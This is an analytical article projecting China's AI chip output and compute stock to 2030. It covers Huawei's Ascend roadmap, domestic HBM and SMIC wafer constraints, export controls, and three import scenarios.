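On the same numbers, growth would slow sharply in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign components in 2026. Suppose that in 2027 Huawei makes 400,000 H100e with Chinese HBM, plus 750,000 950PRs, which don't need HBM. Its output would then fall from 880,000 H100e to just under 800,000. If other designers' output didn't change and 300,000 H100e of chips were smuggled in, China's stock would grow by about 36% in 2027, less than half the 2026 rate. SemiAnalysis forecast a similar fall for 2026 that didn't happen,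 partly because Huawei found a way to use slower memory, so forecasters shouldn't put too much weight on this projection.

### More memory, weaker chips

Nvidia leads Huawei in computing power because it has more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more compute per gigabyte of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. For 2028, the estimated ratios are 11 for HBM and 9 for compute per gigabyte, and the gap is about 100 times.

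If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would trail Nvidia by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and 9 in 2028. Epoch concludes that the main constraint on Huawei is shifting from memory supply to the performance of each chip. It expects Nvidia's best chip to outperform Huawei's by a factor of nearly 7 in 2026 and 17.5 in 2027.

Memory would still limit how many Ascends can be made in 2028, and Epoch assumes this in its projection. An extra stack of HBM will add as much to China's compute stock as before, but it will do less to close the gap with Nvidia.

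Epoch also considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Its output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, which is six times China's total compute stock at the end of 2025 but only 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output. The memory would cost over $40 billion even at a very low price, and Epoch calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Huawei could stretch its own memory supply by putting less memory in each chip. Epoch's projection implies 280 million GB for 2028, enough for about 2.9 million 950DTs with 96 GB each. Those chips would equal 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million. To make the logic dies, SMIC would have to start around 7,400 wafers a month, about as many as Morgan Stanley estimated SMIC used for AI dies in 2025. But the chips would be slower, and each would hold less of a model.

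### Could Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030?

Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in that year alone. Starting from just under a million in 2028, Huawei would have to multiply its output by about 3.5 to 4.2 in each of two consecutive years. The case rests on these assumptions:

- China can process 2 million wafers of ordinary memory and HBM a month by the end of 2030.
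- Memory makers use 30% of those wafers for HBM, or 600,000 a month. That is 18 times the capacity at the end of 2026.
- Huawei makes only one chip that year, the Ascend 980, which is eight times as fast as the 950.
- Each 980 has 384 GB of HBM.

The 30% is the easiest to accept, because it continues the trend in SemiAnalysis' estimates for CXMT, which rise from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028. The 2 million wafer total is much more doubtful. Epoch cites other estimates of 1.4 million, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million H100e. The DRAM capacities that Tom's Hardware does give for running or planned Chinese-owned fabs add up to only about 700,000 wafers a month.

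The memory per chip matters even more, and Epoch had no specification for the 980. A 980 with 384 GB would have three times as much compute per gigabyte as the 960. If Huawei kept the 960's ratio of compute to memory, the same total memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e.

Logic dies could also become the limit. An Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each and provides half an H100e. SMIC's next process, N+4, should fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. Unless Huawei's designs also improve, 12 to 18 million H100e would then need as much silicon as 40 to 60 million of today's dies. If 83 dies on each wafer work and a fifth of the packages fail, SMIC would have to start 50,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027 for all its customers, while Nikkei's sources put the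 whole country's output below 20,000 in early 2026. Epoch's 2030 case therefore needs a very large expansion of logic fabs as well as memory fabs, which its list of assumptions leaves out.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

Huawei is moving faster than it planned a year ago. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times. The 960PR is due in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and each generation has roughly twice the compute of the one before. Huawei also wants to connect far more chips. The Indian Express reports that its largest linked systems can support up to a million processors. Epoch projects that Huawei will make about that many 960s in all of 2028.

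Releasing the 960DT earlier won't necessarily add to China's total compute. The chip has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96 GB version. As long as HBM supply limits production, each gigabyte therefore supports a third less compute in a 960DT than in that version. Buyers may still prefer the 960DT, because a system with fewer, stronger chips needs less networking.

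New memory fabs are a better reason for optimism. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT runs three fabs, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and has plans that could raise its total capacity above 600,000. Its Shanghai fab, which will include HBM lines, should reach volume production in 2027. CXMT can afford the expansion, since it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has set aside about half of its third fab for DRAM.

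Huawei has also designed its own HBM. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news article, the design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. 聯合新聞網's *華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠 明年新一款高頻寬記憶體產品將亮相* reports that Huawei will present the details in San Francisco in February 2027. So far little is public beyond a conference programme entry, which doesn't show how much memory Huawei can make.

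The manufacturing method could make good yields hard to achieve. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together, so one faulty die can ruin the stack it belongs to. A maker that stacks separate dies can test them first and discard the bad ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks would be free of faulty dies. If only 35% work, as Wang and colleagues assumed for CXMT's HBM, almost none would be free of faults. Spare memory cells can rescue some faulty dies, but a fab would still need a much higher yield than CXMT has now.

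Huawei's most reliable way to grow faster may be to avoid HBM. If it doubled its output of 950PR-type chips every year from 750,000 in 2026, it would make 12 million a year by 2030, or about 6 million H100e, using memory that China already produces in quantity. SMIC would have to start about 30,000 wafers a month for these chips. Epoch AI sees no sign of such a plan in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap, although it notes that roadmaps can change when memory is scarce enough. The 960PR's name suggests a successor to the 950PR, but Huawei could build it with or without HBM.

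### Stacked logic

Export controls keep SMIC from getting the equipment it needs to print much smaller transistors, so Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a design it calls LogicFolding. The factory makes two dies with matching copper pads and joins them face to face, a process called hybrid bonding. Signals that would have crossed a wide die can then travel a short distance between the layers, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

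Huawei has started by stacking logic in phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI relays Huawei's claim that the 2026 version fits 238 million transistors above each square millimetre, up from 155 million a year earlier. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Huawei expects to match the performance of leading 1.4 nm chips by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce those chips by 2028. Huawei's first Ascend AI chip with stacked logic, the 990, is due in 2030.

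Large dies are much harder to stack, because both layers have to work. In Epoch's example, yields are 70% for phone dies and 12% for 800 mm² dies, so if dies were paired at random, about half of the phone pairs would work but only about 1% of the large pairs would. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid most of that loss, but heat and alignment also get harder to manage as dies grow.

Even if stacking succeeds, it will add little to China's compute stock by 2030. A chip with two layers of logic uses two dies' worth of silicon, so SMIC gets roughly the same amount of compute from each wafer, apart from a gain in clock speed (up to 13% on Huawei's phone chip). Stacking mainly helps Huawei build more powerful individual chips, which would raise the national total if packaging or networking were the limit, but not if wafer supply were.

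### Reasons to expect slower growth

Export controls cover some tools for making HBM as well as the machines for printing logic. According to Epoch AI's list of chip-stacking equipment, China can freely import the machines that align and bond wafers. The controls cover the machines that fill the vertical copper connections through each layer, and some of those that etch the holes. Ordinary HBM needs these connections in every stack. According to the Russian article, Huawei's own HBM uses bonded wafers instead, but a five-layer stack would normally still need some path through the silicon.

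Packaging is likely to become harder with each generation. To make the 980 eight times as fast as the 950 on a process only 20% denser, Huawei would need about 5,300 mm² of logic in one package, or thirteen dies of today's size. If the package also held eight memory stacks and the plant attached each part correctly 98% of the time, 65% of packages would work, compared with 89% for the 950DT. Better circuit designs would reduce the silicon needed. Larger dies would reduce the number of parts to attach, but would also lower SMIC's yields.

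CXMT still has a strong incentive to keep making ordinary memory. Its gross margin was almost 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and while those profits pay for new fabs, they also make HBM less attractive. Competition for memory between Huawei and other Chinese chip designers matters less, since memory that goes to Cambricon or Alibaba still adds to China's stock.

### Three scenarios to 2030

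All three scenarios start with 3.24 million H100e at the end of 2026 and lose 5% of the stock each year. Chinese designers together made about 1.13 million H100e in 2026, and their output grows from there. The low end of each range combines all the low inputs and the high end combines all the high ones, so the ranges are not 90% intervals.

| | Imports closed | Imports open | Faster domestic ramp |
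|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (H100e per year) | none | 50,000 to 180,000 in 2027, then 0.9 to 2.8 million | none |
| Smuggled chips (H100e per year) | 100,000 to 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 |
| Yearly growth of domestic output | 10 to 50% | 5 to 45% | 80 to 100% |
| Domestic output in 2030 (H100e) | 1.7 to 5.7 million | 1.4 to 5.0 million | 12 to 18 million |
| Stock at the end of 2030 (H100e) | 8 to 18 million | 10 to 23 million | 26 to 37 million |
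| Average yearly growth of the stock | 27 to 53% | 34 to 63% | 69 to 84% |

The *imports closed* scenario is the closest to policy in December 2026, when Nvidia no longer ships H200s and Beijing is withholding approval for large imports. The growth of 10 to 50% in domestic output is based on Epoch's projection for 2028. If Huawei makes a million H100e from Chinese HBM and again makes 750,000 950PRs, and other designers turn their share of CXMT's memory into chips at the same rate, China makes about 1.8 million H100e that year, which is growth of 28% a year from 2026.

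The Chinese government seems to expect something similar. 24 Chasa reports that it plans for 10,000 exaflops, which is about 10 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit. ServerNews gives 2030 as the date for a fourfold increase, which fits that figure.

In the *Imports open* scenario, China can import only workstation cards in 2027. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that Nvidia is expected to give much of its manufacturing capacity to newer chips. From 2028, the US and Chinese governments allow larger sales, ranging from the estimated H200 cap of 890,000 a year to the 2.8 million H100e that China might have bought as B30As. Competition from these imports slows the growth of China's domestic output by five percentage points.

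Even the lower figure would require a new decision by the US government, because the cap shrinks as American customers move from H200s to newer chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes a US-China détente that new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could still upset. But if the two governments agreed on sales of current chips, imports could far exceed the figures in the table. Five percent of Nvidia's projected output in 2028 would be about 5 million H100e, nearly three times what Chinese designers would make that year.

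*Faster domestic ramp* applies Epoch's range for Huawei in 2030 to all Chinese designers combined. It requires most of the new memory and logic fabs to open on time and their yields to improve quickly. The table assumes output grows at a steady rate. If output reached only 1.8 million H100e in 2028 and most of the growth came afterwards, the stock at the end of 2030 would be lower, at 22 to 31 million.

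Nvidia's projected output would keep China's share of the world total low in all three scenarios. If Nvidia makes about 50 million H100e in 2027 and 100 million in 2028, and its annual output then stays flat through 2030, China would hold about 2% of the world's compute at the bottom of the closed scenario's range and just under 9% at the top of the fastest scenario's range. China's domestic output would have to double every year until 2030 for the country to end the decade with roughly its 2025 share.
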